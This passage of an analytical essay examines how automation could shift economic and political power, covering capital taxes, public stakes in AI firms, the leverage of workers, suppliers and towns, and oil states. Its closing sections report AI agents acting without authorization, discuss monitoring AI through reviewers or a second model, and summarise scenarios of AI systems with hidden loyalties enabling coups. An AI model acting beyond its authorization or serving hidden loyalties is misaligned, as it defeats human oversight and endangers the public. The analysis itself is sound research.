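| Compulsory public stake in AI firms | A legislature, and probably the courts | Yes, if the firms pay dividends | Only if the shares carry enough votes |
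| Negotiated stake in one firm | The government and the firm's board | Not directly | Whatever the contract allows |
| Share of computing power for everyone | The owners of the computers | Yes, if people can sell it | Over their own share only |

### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel mainly recommend a tax on capital that rises steeply with wealth. They want to spread capital itself, because otherwise only a few people would have any economic power. In a note added in January 2026, they concede that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out in equal amounts, would do less damage to saving. But that tax would give people an income while capital went on concentrating.

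Albrecht objects that workers could end up bearing the burden of a capital tax. If savers insist on a certain after-tax return, they'll save less until the pre-tax return rises enough to provide it. With less capital to work with, workers earn less. The earlier example shows roughly how large this effect is. Output starts at 100, wages at 60 and capital at 300, with an elasticity of substitution of one and depreciation of 5 percent a year. Workers receive all the tax revenue.

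| Tax on income from capital, after depreciation | Capital | Wages | Revenue | Workers' total | Owners' income after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 60.0 | 0 | 60.0 | 25.0 |
| 20% | 236 | 54.5 | 4.9 | 59.4 | 19.6 |
| 50% | 134 | 43.4 | 11.1 | 54.5 | 11.1 |

At a 50 percent tax rate, workers lose more in wages than they gain from the tax. The tax still makes incomes more equal, because owners lose an even larger share of their income. Mowshowitz suspects that Albrecht is really concerned with how well workers live, while Patel cares about inequality itself. Judging by the table, whether the tax helps can depend on which of these concerns it is meant to address.

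The result depends heavily on how savers respond. If they kept all 300 of their capital invested, the 50 percent tax would raise 12.5 without reducing wages, and workers would have 72.5. Workers would probably end up with somewhere between 54.5 and 72.5. When machines do all the work, the objection mostly disappears because there are no wages to reduce. The tax would slow growth instead, but people with no capital and no wages would clearly be better off with a share of a smaller economy than with no share of a larger one.

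Owners can also escape taxes by moving their capital abroad. They don't need to ship their machines, because they can put new ones in a country with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel calculate that if owners reinvest everything, the low-tax country will have twice as much capital as the other after around a decade at a return of 5 percent, or after a year at a return of 100 percent. Robot factories also wouldn't need a skilled local workforce. The United States forced Switzerland to weaken its bank secrecy in 2010 by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to its banks. Such a threat might not work on a tax haven whose automated economy had outgrown those of the countries making it.

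Land can't be moved to escape a tax, but Trammell and Patel put the income from natural resources at no more than about 5 percent of the total, which limits what taxing it could raise. They would also tax large inheritances and use some of the money to give every child a sum at birth. People seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they spend themselves, so an inheritance tax should reduce saving less than other taxes on capital do. Mowshowitz replies that there will be little to inherit if medicine keeps the very rich alive.

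The United States has begun a small version of the payment at birth. A 2025 law gives each American child born from 2025 to 2028 $1,000 in an account that invests in American shares. If the account grows 10 percent a year, it will hold about $5,600 when the child turns 18. About 3.6 million children are born each year, so the government adds about $3.6 billion. American households and nonprofits hold about $74 trillion of shares, according to Market Realist's *Felix Nikolas Prehn*, so each year's payments buy about 0.005 percent of them.

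### Funds that already exist

Alaska's voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution. It receives at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals, and since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend. Politicians can't spend the principal without another public vote, but they can change the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. The dividend was $3,284 per person in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Residents have no direct say in what the fund buys or how it votes its shares.

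Norway's sovereign wealth fund was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or roughly $350,000 per Norwegian. The government may spend the fund's expected real return, which it estimates at 3 percent a year, or over $10,000 per person. Norwegians receive this money as public services and lower taxes rather than as dividends. The fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares and uses its votes. In November 2025 it voted against a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk that could be worth $1 trillion, but the other shareholders easily approved it.

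Both funds began with oil revenue, which governments could claim without taking shares from anyone. AI companies already have owners, so a government that wants a stake has to buy it, acquire it through taxation or seize it.

### A public stake in AI companies

Reich's fund would hold half of all AI shares. At the valuations given earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX together are worth about $4.1 trillion. Half of that is about $6,000 for each of some 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 3 percent a year, as Norway's does, each person would get about $180 a year. At the same rate, a fund holding half of the $74 trillion of shares that households and nonprofits own would pay each person about $3,300. So a fund limited to AI companies couldn't replace wages at today's prices, though it might if those companies came to earn most of the country's income. Their shares would also cost far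 more by then, which is a reason to start the fund early.

Reich doesn't say how the fund would get its shares. Buying half of the three companies would cost about $2 trillion. Congress could instead make companies issue new shares to the fund, but existing owners would probably argue in court that this seized their property without the compensation the Constitution requires. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, proposed a slower method in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would pay a tax in shares worth 2.5 percent of their value. A fund that kept all these shares would own half of each company after about 28 years. Altman wanted to give citizens shares and cash, which would spread ownership more directly but let people sell their shares.

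Even half the shares might not give a public fund control. Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so a fund with half of the ordinary shares would have at most about a quarter of the votes. A law could give the public's shares more votes, but the founders would probably fight it harder because they would lose power as well as money.

The American government has shown that it can own shares without using them to direct a company. In August 2025 it took about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel, largely in exchange for grants that Congress had already approved. It got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The administration and Intel could arrange this between themselves. Any gain goes to the Treasury, and citizens will receive it only if a later government pays it out.

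In October 2025, Anthropic listed national funds with stakes in AI among possible responses to very rapid disruption. OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested giving everyone a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate. Selling it would give them an income that rose and fell with the price of computing. The company would still own the computers, train the model and decide what it may be used for.

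## Whether owners need the cooperation of staff, suppliers and communities

A company that owns its computers and controls its own votes still needs people to work for it, sell to it and let it build. How much these people can demand depends on what their refusal would cost. A rough ceiling is

cost of refusal = income lost per day × days until a replacement is ready + extra cost of the replacement

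The table uses invented figures for a data centre that earns $10 million a day and leaves out the extra cost of replacements.

| Who refuses | Income lost | Days to replace them | Cost to the owner | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 guards and cleaners | 10% | 3 | $3 million | $3,000 |
| 5 engineers who alone understand the cooling system | 100% | 60 | $600 million | $120 million |
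| 1 million people whose jobs machines took years ago | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Staying at home gives the million displaced workers no leverage over the data centre, because it no longer employs them. They would have to put pressure on the owner in some other way, such as voting or blocking the road. The five engineers could in theory hold out for $120 million each, but they would rarely get it. If any one of them can keep the cooling running, a refusal works only when all five join it, and the owner will train a sixth after the first threat. Still, five people can agree much more easily than a thousand can.

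### Staff who can leave

The clearest case at an AI company is OpenAI's. On 17 November 2023 its nonprofit board used its formal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs. Altman was back within the week, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

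At the time, OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. If a walkout had destroyed all of that, the loss would have been about $112 million per employee. The staff risked little by threatening to leave, because Microsoft would have paid them to continue the same work. They also had their own shares to protect. They used their power to restore an executive whom the board was supposed to restrain, so powerful staff don't necessarily act as a check on the people at the top.

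Google's employees have had mixed results when protesting the company's government contracts. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, which helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 workers after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. It dropped the weapons promise in February 2025.

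"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026, had over 1,100 signatories at launch, more people than OpenAI employed in 2023, but it did not bind any company. A signature puts little pressure on an employer unless the signatory might also resign or refuse to work. In 2023, almost all the staff of a single company, OpenAI, threatened to resign. If the letter's signatories are spread across many companies, each company can probably manage without the few it employs. A company that gave in alone might also fall behind its competitors, which makes executives more reluctant to go first.

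### A contract that limited automation

Workers who are easy to replace individually can still be powerful if they stop work together at a point that many other businesses depend on. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers went on strike for three days at ports from Maine to Texas. The bank J.P. Morgan estimated that the strike could cost the American economy between $3.8 billion and $4.5 billion a day, or roughly $90,000 a day for each striker.

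Dockworkers in the International Longshoremen's Association won a 62 percent pay rise over six years. Their union then negotiated a contract that bars fully automated port equipment. Employers can introduce machinery that still involves people, but only if they protect union jobs.

The contract covers only those ports and protects dockworkers only until September 2030, when employers can make another offer. Dockworkers on the Pacific coast accepted such an offer in 1960, letting employers mechanise in return for a fund that paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. They made this bargain while employers still needed their labour, and a union that waited until machines could run the whole port would have no such leverage.

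### As AI does more of the work

Automation can make the remaining staff more powerful for a while. If machines had let 77 people do the work of OpenAI's 770, the same $86 billion would have come to about $1.1 billion per person. The people at Anthropic who supervise research done by AI may already be gaining this kind of power.

But AI also makes the engineers quicker to replace. It can record how they run the cooling system, train their successors or take over the job. If replacing them took one day instead of 60, their refusal would cost $10 million instead of $600 million. So the leverage of the last few employees could grow for years and then disappear suddenly once a machine can do their work.

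Employees also know what the company is doing, and they can tell others even when the company no longer needs their labour. A company with 20 employees has fewer potential witnesses than one with 2,000. It may also find it easier to choose people who will keep quiet, or to pay them enough to stay silent.

### Suppliers with a veto

A data centre is useless without chips, and its owner depends on other companies to supply them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Google and Amazon have designed their own chips, which makes them less dependent on Nvidia, but they still rely on outside manufacturers. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns on a chip, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells them.

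ASML could in principle stop the expansion of advanced chip-making by refusing to deliver its machines, but it has little reason to, since it would lose most of its income. Governments can more credibly threaten to block deliveries because they don't bear most of the lost sales. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China. In April 2025 the United States told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip there, although both Nvidia and its Chinese customers wanted the sales. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. The US government relented within months, but the Chinese authorities then discouraged their companies from buying the chip.

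A veto like this lasts until someone builds a substitute. Chinese engineers reportedly had a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in 2025, after years of work, but it hadn't yet made working chips. AI might shorten such projects by helping with the design, but someone still has to make extremely precise mirrors and light sources.

A shortage of even very cheap parts can stop a factory. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips, and China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factories. Honda had to stop production at a plant in Mexico because it lacked components that cost a tiny fraction of the price of a car. Owners who want to be self-sufficient would therefore need to control thousands of little-known suppliers as well as the famous ones, or keep large stocks of their products.

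### Owners against owners

If owners acted as one class, suppliers and staff would have less power, because they couldn't turn to a competing owner for a better deal. In practice, owners often compete for them, which gives them leverage. OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave in 2023 because Microsoft wanted to hire them. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million, which it would have had no reason to do if its rivals had agreed not to recruit its staff.

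Owners of AI companies also act against one another. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the next year he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for control of it, which the board refused. In June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its models. A business that relies on another company's AI therefore has a supplier that may become a competitor.

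Owners sometimes work together against their staff. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million in 2015 to settle a lawsuit by about 64,000 engineers, who accused them of agreeing not to recruit one another's employees. The agreements were probably easier to keep because only a few companies competed for those engineers. A smaller class of owners could find such agreements even easier to keep, and a single owner wouldn't need them.

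### Neighbours who refuse

People who live near a planned data centre can delay it even if they don't work for it or buy anything from it. Asya Walters of the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal thinks a community has a good chance of stopping a $10 billion project, because operators spend so much before they get permission, according to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects*.

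Suppose a developer has spent $2 billion by the time the town votes, pays 8 percent a year to finance it, and would earn a profit of $1 billion a year once the site opened. A year's delay costs the developer $1.16 billion, or $232,000 for each of the town's 5,000 households. If the developer has another site that could open only three months later, the town's refusal costs a quarter as much, or $58,000 per household. Each town's bargaining power therefore depends on whether other towns also refuse.

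Many communities now refuse to cooperate with data center projects. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data center projects in the first three months of the year. Their total value was almost as high as that of the projects blocked or delayed in all of 2025.

| Source of the count | Period | What it covers | Projects | Value |
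|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | About $130 billion |

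The value for 2025 comes from Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE*, which also gives a figure of $152 billion. The number of projects comes from Fortune (2026). The second-quarter figures are in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Relae's figures are in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026), and Heatmap Pro's are in Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

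Relae's and Heatmap Pro's totals for the same three months differ by a factor of two, so nobody knows the true total very precisely. Heatmap Pro thinks its figure is probably too low, because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. The counts for earlier quarters include delayed projects, which may still go ahead.

Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects in Relae's count, formally denying seven and ruling out four through zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five. Residents object mainly to data centres' use of water, land and electricity, and to the new power lines and substations they need. They also object to paying for this infrastructure. One resident quoted by Fortune complained that the utility's customers pay for the improvements instead of the developer.

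Local opposition can stop both large and small data centres. In New Brunswick, New Jersey, the city council unanimously rejected a fairly small one less than two weeks after the plan became public, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). More than 300 local governments have imposed bans or moratoriums. In Monterey Park, California, voters blocked data centres themselves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers reach deal in high-stakes fight over regulating data centers* (2026).

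Companies have kept building data centres despite opposition. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent nearly $500 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while Heatmap Pro counted at least $260 billion of cancelled projects. These amounts aren't directly comparable, because a project's value covers several years of spending and many of the developers are other companies. Some of the cancelled projects might never have gone ahead anyway. Opposition is also only one cause of delay. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites an estimate that up to half of the world's data centres due in 2026 could be late, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment.

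### Ways around a refusal

A developer who is refused can build elsewhere, but there are now fewer easy places to do so. Data Center Watch found opposition groups in every American state except Hawaii by the middle of 2026. New York has paused state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more, for up to a year according to the Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). Abroad, Scotland has frozen planning permission for the largest new sites, according to The News International. Officials in Seoul want developers to get the consent of most residents within 200 metres. These obstacles slow relocation without preventing it, so any one town can ask for more in return for accepting a data centre.

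Developers can also sue. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Hill County, a rural county in Texas, approved a moratorium in May 2026 and dropped it a month later, after a developer demanded $100 million in damages. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began within weeks anyway, according to Fortune.

A state can take decisions about data centres away from its towns. In the past two years, at least nine states have considered a total of 12 bills that would limit local control over data centres and AI, and West Virginia has passed such a law, according to Truthout's *As Cities Try to Regulate Data Centers, More States Work to Block Their Efforts*. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that this may not work as it did for housing, because data centres are so unpopular. Heatmap Pro's August poll found that 75 percent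 of Americans would oppose one near their home. California has instead given local communities more oversight of where data centres go, according to CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities*. A governor or legislator who overrides a town also has to face its voters, and the industry can't count on every state to override its towns.

### The Texas pause

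Developers also went to Texas, which is on course to overtake Virginia as the largest American data centre market. On 3 August 2026 its governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the main Texas grid, and said none could proceed until the audit was complete. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), the grid operator, ERCOT, had received requests for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand. About 90 percent of the new requests came from data centres.

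ERCOT stopped its first group study of these requests. It also stopped giving data centres that use 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

The order didn't cover places outside ERCOT's territory, such as El Paso, and TechSpot notes that it exempted projects with their own power because they didn't need the grid. Private power was already a realistic option for a large company. Five weeks earlier, the oil company Chevron had agreed to power a huge Microsoft data centre in West Texas with natural gas for 20 years, according to Hallas (2026), *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*.

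But a site with its own power station still needs permits. Texas regulators adopted rules to stop large data centres from diverting existing power away from the grid, according to DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026), so a developer can't freely take over a plant that already serves the public. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency, which handles the air pollution permits a gas-fired plant would normally need, to halt permits for data centres. For about eight weeks, the state was officially holding up self-powered projects too. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that critics found the agency had still cleared some construction permits.

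The agency resumed issuing permits on 16 November, two weeks after Abbott lost re-election to an opponent who had promised a longer pause. As of 28 November, National Law Review had found no sign that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT's reports on the audit were due on 10 December.

The audit also gave the state information that an earlier survey had failed to collect. Regulators had sent 377 data-centre companies a survey about power and water earlier in the year, and only 28 replied. When a grid connection depended on answering, ERCOT got responses from 93 percent of 465 projects. The two groups aren't identical, but the gap in response rates is so large that the threat of being refused a connection probably explains most of it.

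ERCOT's sorting of the requests suggests that many were speculative. In September it conditionally put projects totalling 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded projects totalling 302.2 gigawatts from the first study. Blocking a project that nobody would have built barely hurts its developer, so communities have less power than the number of blocked projects implies.

### Machines that follow instructions

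Replacing staff with machines frees owners from strikes and resignations only if the machines follow instructions. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that their agents had acted without authorization. These laboratories know more about the systems than most of their customers do, so a factory owner who bought the same systems would have little reason to expect better control over them.

AI systems may all disobey at once, which employees usually don't. Suppose each of 100 employees has a 1 percent chance of seriously disobeying in a given year, and each decides independently. The chance that ten or more disobey in the same year is less than one in a million. But if 100 copies of one AI model share a fault that has a 1 percent chance of appearing that year, there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 disobey. Employees can act together too, as OpenAI's did, but they usually have to talk about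 it first, and they can say what they want in return.

An owner could use a different company's model to check the first one. That would catch faults the two models don't share, but the owner would then depend on another supplier. Or the owner could keep people to check the work, and the number needed would depend on how far the owner can trust the machines. If the machines make a million important decisions a day and one person can review 200, reviewing everything takes 5,000 people and reviewing 1 percent takes 50. If the machines were so reliable that checking one decision in 10,000 was enough, one person could do each day's checks in half a day.

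Even 5,000 reviewers would be a tiny workforce for a whole economy, so unreliable machines wouldn't necessarily bring back mass employment. But the owners would depend on a small group who, much like the five engineers, had the knowledge and authority to shut production down.

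## Whether a government still needs its population

Owners who had replaced all their staff would still hold only a legal claim to their machines. A share certificate is valuable because courts recognise it and police enforce their rulings, and a government can withdraw that protection. Until the late 1960s, a few large companies took most of the profit from oil outside the West and controlled the shipping and marketing of almost all the world's petroleum. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) describes how nearly every oil exporter in the developing world then seized the companies' local assets, with seizures peaking between 1973 and 1976.

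A small class can keep an automated economy only if a government protects the class's property or the class becomes the government. Governments have reasons to take account of everyone else, because they tax people's wages, fear revolt, and need people to serve as soldiers and officials. Automation could weaken each of these reasons.

### Taxes on wages

Suppose a government spends 30 out of a national income of 100. It taxes wages at 40 percent and income from capital at 15 percent.

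| | Wages are 60 | Wages are 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from wages | 24 | 4 |
| Revenue from capital | 6 | 13.5 |
| Total revenue | 30 | 17.5 |
| Extra revenue if schooling raises wages by 10% | 2.4 | 0.4 |

If the schooling costs 2, the government makes a profit of 0.4 on it when wages are 60 and a loss of 1.6 when they are 10. A government that cared only about revenue would stop paying for it at the lower wage level. It could still collect 30 by raising the tax on capital from 15 to 29 percent. But how well most people did would then hardly affect its budget, which would depend on the machines instead.

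Real governments are much closer to the middle column. In the 2024 fiscal year, personal income tax and payroll taxes supplied about 84 percent of American federal revenue, though some of that income tax fell on capital. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine put corporate taxes at 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. They suggest watching how this share changes, and would worry if AI companies came to provide as large a share of revenue elsewhere as oil does in Norway (about 30 percent) or Saudi Arabia (75 percent).

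### Conceding or repressing

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain much of the spread of democracy as a concession by elites who feared revolution. An elite can give people enough to prevent a revolt, or it can pay for repression and risk its failure.

Suppose an elite has an income of 100 and people will settle for transfers of 35. Repression costs 30 and carries a 10 percent risk that the elite loses everything. The elite concedes, because that leaves it with 65, while repression leaves it with an average of 63 (a 90 percent chance of keeping 70). Now suppose surveillance and automated weapons reduce the cost of repression to 15 and the risk to 2 percent. Repression then leaves the elite with an average of 83.3, so it represses instead of conceding.

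An elite that cares only about its average income will concede at most

income − (1 − risk) × (income − cost of repression)

| Who does the policing | Cost of repression | Risk of losing everything | Kept on average after repression | Most the elite would concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 10% | 63 | 37 |
| People and machines | 15 | 2% | 83.3 | 16.7 |
| Machines alone | 1 | 0.1% | 98.9 | 1.1 |

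When people and machines share the policing, a crowd can still get a concession of 16 by asking for it, but gets nothing if it insists on 35. The concession shrinks as repression gets easier, but it almost disappears only when repression is nearly free and nearly certain to work.

Economic growth has the opposite effect. If the elite's income rises to 1,000 while repression still costs 15 and carries a 2 percent risk, the elite will concede up to 34.7, almost as much as people originally wanted. It has far more to lose, so even a small risk matters more, and it can afford concessions more easily. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that in an economy this rich, a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort, though whether anyone could make the owners pay it is a separate question.

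Acemoglu and Robinson add that people can't keep up the threat of revolt all the time. If they can threaten it only one year in five, an elite that promises 35 every year but pays only when threatened gives up an average of 7 a year. People who foresee this will demand something harder to take back, such as the vote, which lets them set the transfers in quiet years too. But if the threat of revolt disappeared for good, an elite could try to take back the vote as well, and somebody else with power would have to stop it.

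### People who can refuse orders

In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. The KGB's elite Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed on its third day. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways soldiers and police restrain a government. They can refuse a particular order, and they can overthrow a government that harms the people they come from, or stand aside while others do.

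Suppose a coup needs ten army units, and each commander has a 90 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. If the plotters can replace all ten units with machines run by one AI system, and that system also has a 90 percent chance of obeying, their chance rises to 90 percent. If its designers instead trained the system to refuse illegal orders, and the training works nine times out of ten, the plotters' chance falls to 10 percent. Automating an army could therefore make a coup easier or harder, depending on who sets the machines' rules and who can change them.

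Officials also matter, though less dramatically. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even basic tasks such as collecting taxes rely mostly on voluntary compliance, and that officials use their own judgement when applying the law. AI officials wouldn't take bribes or build up private followings, which would benefit most citizens. But they also wouldn't leak a document or quietly lose a file because an order seemed wrong, unless somebody had designed them to.

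### What oil has done to governments

Some governments get most of their money from a resource such as oil instead of from taxes on their people's work. Political scientists call their countries rentier states. No government has yet relied on AI profits in this way, so rentier states are the nearest thing to a test of whether governments stop answering to people they don't need to tax.

The political scientist Michael Ross ran one of the first large tests in 2001. Using data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997, he examined whether oil exports predicted how democratic a country would be five years later, controlling for its income, religion and earlier democracy score. On a scale from 0 to 10, dependence on oil at the level of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lowered the predicted score by 1.5 points.

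Taxes seemed to explain only part of this. When Ross accounted for the share of revenue each government raised through taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 percent. Accounting for military spending shrank it by 6 percent in a smaller sample. His tax measure combined taxes on wages with taxes on company profits, so it can't show what happens when a government stops taxing workers and taxes AI companies instead.

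Oil also did less damage in richer countries. For a country of 20 million people that discovered $10 billion a year of oil, the test predicted a loss of 0.93 points if the average income was $800 and 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this line of research in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil, such as a long history of weak institutions. They therefore compared each country with its own past, using data going back as far as 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to prevent democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they thought only eight might have suffered politically from them.

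Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and accepted the result for the years before the 1970s, but disputed the rest. They argued that Haber and Menaldo should have tested whether oil countries became democratic as fast as other countries, rather than whether they became more democratic at all. They also pointed out that foreign companies, rather than governments, kept the oil money for most of the period. After 1980, countries with less than $100 of oil income per person became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with more. With a threshold of $500, countries below it did so at five times the rate of those above it.

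Blanco, O'Connor and Nugent (2016), in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, then studied 61 oil producers from 1974 to 2008 and found no reliable long-run effect of oil on democracy, even after 1980. But their method only works for countries whose democracy scores change, so for the most common measure they had to leave out nine countries whose scores never did, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. If oil keeps autocracies in place, one would expect to see the effect in these countries.

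*Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined the results of 29 studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy overall, but a positive one in Latin America. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, think researchers may be further from agreement than they were a decade earlier.

Researchers agree more about which governments oil protects. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) finds strong evidence that oil makes autocracies last longer, but mixed evidence about its effect on existing democracies. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, studied 12 countries that found oil. According to Drago and Laine, most became less democratic, but those that were already fairly democratic were not harmed. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) similarly find signs of a curse in 100 developing countries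 when they don't account for the institutions those countries already had. Guyana recently made a huge oil discovery, and Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil hasn't transformed its politics as the theory predicts.

Andersen and Ross found that oil began to protect autocrats once the money went to governments instead of companies. This complicates proposals to give the public a stake in AI through the state. AI profits now go mostly to companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s. A government that took over the AI profits would have an income that didn't depend on its people, and only its political institutions would make it share that income.

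### Qatar and Norway

Qatar has about three million residents, and roughly one in ten is a citizen. Foreigners do well over 90 percent of the work. The government doesn't tax wages, and it gives citizens free schooling and healthcare and, in many cases, a public job. Citizens have little say in how the country is run. Qatar held its first national election for its legislative council in 2021, and a referendum in 2024 abolished those elections.

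Qatar's foreign workers are indispensable as a group but have almost no political power, because they can't vote and the country can send any of them home and recruit replacements. Citizens contribute much less to production but live far better, so citizenship has mattered more than being needed for production. In an automated economy, machines would replace the foreign workers, but the country would still have to settle who counted as a citizen with a claim on the income.

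Norway also receives a great deal of money from oil and gas, but an elected parliament decides how to use it. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press, before anyone found oil there. Norwegians also still work and pay tax on their wages, so Norway's example doesn't show whether democracy survives when people do neither.

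Autocracies with similar resources can treat their people very differently. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, according to Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain Oman's welfare state mainly by its rulers' fear of revolt, which fits Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning. Their explanation also suggests that Omanis could have fared much worse if the sultan had commanded an army of machines.

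AI differs from oil in several ways, and not all of them make AI look worse. Oil states sell to foreign customers who mostly earn wages, but a fully automated world economy would have no such customers. Oil states also need people as engineers, guards and clerks, and have a reason to educate them because the oil will run out. On the other hand, a ruler can collect money from an oil field because it can't leave the country, while the owners of data centres can build the next one elsewhere. Much of the AI industry is also developing in countries that were already democracies, where the evidence of harm from oil is weakest.

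### Why the threat could be greater than oil

Drago and Laine argue that AI would have all the political effects of oil and more. They think powerful organisations look after people either because people bring in revenue or because people can threaten their hold on power. A government that lives on AI profits loses the first reason, and AI that replaces soldiers and officials removes much of the second. They don't expect demand for human teachers to save teachers' jobs, because nobody with money would have a reason to fund the schools. They also expect competition between countries to discourage generosity, since a country that taxed its AI companies to pay a basic income might fall behind one that didn't.

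But politicians in a democracy need votes as well as revenue, and people who produce nothing can still vote. Norway is the obvious example. Drago and Laine reply that few countries are as well governed as Norway, and that global freedom declined in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row. They agree that a country probably has to be a democracy already to escape the outcome they predict. Their argument is therefore a much better prediction for autocracies than for the countries where most AI companies are based, unless AI also weakens democracy there.

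Kulveit and colleagues explain how people might lose their influence over governments and the economy without anyone planning it. They distinguish the influence people use deliberately, through votes, purchases and strikes, from the influence they have because institutions can't work without them. As AI replaces people, companies gain money and use it to shape laws and public opinion in ways that make further replacement easier. In the milder version, people grow richer but their elections decide less, because politicians rely on AI for advice, for drafting laws and even for explaining what the law is. In the harsher version, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities in a booming economy.

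It isn't obvious why the people in charge would let this happen. If AI follows the instructions of those who own the machines and sign the laws, power moves to them rather than away from humanity as a whole. That would be bad for most people, but it is a different problem, with identifiable people to blame and perhaps to stop. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition replaces anyone who insists on slower human judgement. This is persuasive for a firm with many rivals but less so for a large government, which can impose the same rule on every firm in its territory. The danger then comes mostly from competition between countries. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. People who noticed that they were losing power might interrupt AI's progress.

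Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways AI could help a very small group deliberately seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal to them alone. The head of an AI company could have its systems build hidden loyalties into later systems, including ones that armies eventually buy. A few people could also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack other people's weapons. The plotters wouldn't need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened.

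In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country in a tense rivalry hurries to buy robot soldiers. The designers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first if the two conflict. This makes a coup possible even if no one intended one.

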